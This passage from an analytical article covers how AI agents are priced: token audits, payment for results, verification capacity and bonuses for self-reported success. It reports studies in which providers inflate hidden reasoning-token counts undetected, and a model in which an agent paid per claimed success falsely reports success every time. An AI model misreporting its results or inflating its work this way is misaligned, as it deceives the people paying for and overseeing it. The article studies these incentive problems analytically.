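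*CoIn* (2025) proposed that a trusted third party audit hidden tokens. *Token Inflation* (2026) showed that a dishonest provider could defeat the audit by reusing or inventing plausible passages of reasoning, which in experiments inflated the count by an average of 1,469 per cent without detection. The experiments do not show that any company has done this. *Token Inflation* concludes that stronger protection requires tying the count to evidence of the computation. That would stop providers from billing for tokens they never produced, but it would not show that the tokens they did produce were useful.

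### Paying for results

Several AI providers now promote payment for results. *Teaming Up with AI* gives the example of a recruitment agent that earns one amount for each successful candidate it screens and another for each hire. The provider then bears the cost of failed attempts and wasted tokens, as in the contracts that Dütting and colleagues recommend for AI agents.

One objection is that the provider cannot predict its costs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that token use in programming tasks varies widely and is hard to predict, and concludes that charging for use will probably remain the most practical option for now. Unpredictable costs matter less to a large provider than to a single contractor, because random differences between tasks average out over thousands of jobs, unless customers send the provider mainly the tasks they expect to be expensive.

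The success payment still determines which tasks the provider will attempt. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models a firm that pays the provider 20 per cent of the value of each software repair that passes verification. If a repair is worth 100 and has an 80 per cent chance of success, the provider expects to be paid 16. It will therefore not make an attempt that costs 30, although the attempt is worth 80 on average.

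Someone also has to check the results. In the paper's model, an employee supervises the agent for 30 hours a week and spends about 15 minutes on each task, so the firm can verify the results of at most 120 attempts a week, however many the agent could make. The paper compares the two pricing schemes by calculation and does not report a trial of the whole contract.

A payer may not know every shortcut that a software agent could take. Dütting and colleagues describe a result by Carroll (2015) for a payer that knows only some of the agent's possible actions. Under a broad range of assumptions, the contract that guarantees the payer the most profit pays the agent a fixed share of the value produced.

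If the payer offers the original contractor half the task's value, or 105 for success, an honest attempt earns the contractor 0.9 × 105 − 60 = 34.50 on average. The contractor will take an unknown shortcut only if it earns at least as much. The payer receives the other half of the value, so it also keeps at least 34.50. The cheapest success payment, 66.67, does not protect the payer this way, because the contractor gains nothing from working. The guarantee of 34.50 depends on the payer measuring the value correctly, so it does not cover shortcuts that make a failure look like a success.

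### When the agent reports its own success

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models a software agent that works for the same user over a long period and reports whether each task succeeded. If the user pays a bonus for each reported success and never checks, the agent does best by reporting success every time. The bonus then works like a fixed wage and gives the agent no reason to try.

If the payer checks a share s of the claims and pays nothing for those it finds false, trying raises the agent's average pay by only s(p − p0) times the bonus, so the bonus must be at least c/(s(p − p0)). The following figures are for the original contractor, who never succeeds without trying.

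| Share of claims checked | Smallest bonus | Average pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.67 | 60 | 0 |
| Half | 133.33 | 126.67 | 66.67 |
| One in ten | 666.67 | 660 | 600 |

If a task is worth 210, the payer must check at least 34 per cent of the claims to avoid a loss. It could check fewer if it were able to fine the agent for false claims. With one claim in ten checked and a bonus of 66.67, any fine above 600 would make the agent admit its failures.

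Su also considers using several independent checks. If two checks each catch 70 per cent of false claims, only 9 per cent escape both. Su presents this figure as an upper limit on the share of claims that are false, but it is only a limit on the chance that a given false claim escapes. If an agent succeeded one time in ten and always claimed success, checks that caught 90 per cent of false claims would still let through 9 false claims for every 10 true ones.

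Su then simulated 3,000 tasks under four arrangements, running each arrangement 20 times. The last column counts bonuses as a cost to the payer.

| Arrangement | Tasks that really succeeded | Claimed successes that were false | Net value to the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% | 5,269 |
| Bonus for claims, no checks | 54.7% | 33.3% | −3,166 |
| Bonus with checks | 63.2% | 14.8% | −766 |
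| Bonus, checks, and resources matched to each task | 81.1% | 11.5% | 6,986 |

The unchecked bonus produced almost no extra work. Adding checks improved the results but still left the payer worse off than with no bonus. But the simulated agents followed rules that made them respond to pay, so these figures illustrate the theory rather than test it.

A separate experiment used two real language models, 60 tasks and 240 runs. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, although an experiment of this size could miss a small one. Choosing the model and computing resources to suit each task raised success on the hardest group from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. That improvement came from the choice of model and resources, so it is not evidence that offering a model payment improves its performance. Payment per result can still influence the company that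 runs a model, because it pays for the computing and decides how much to spend on each attempt.
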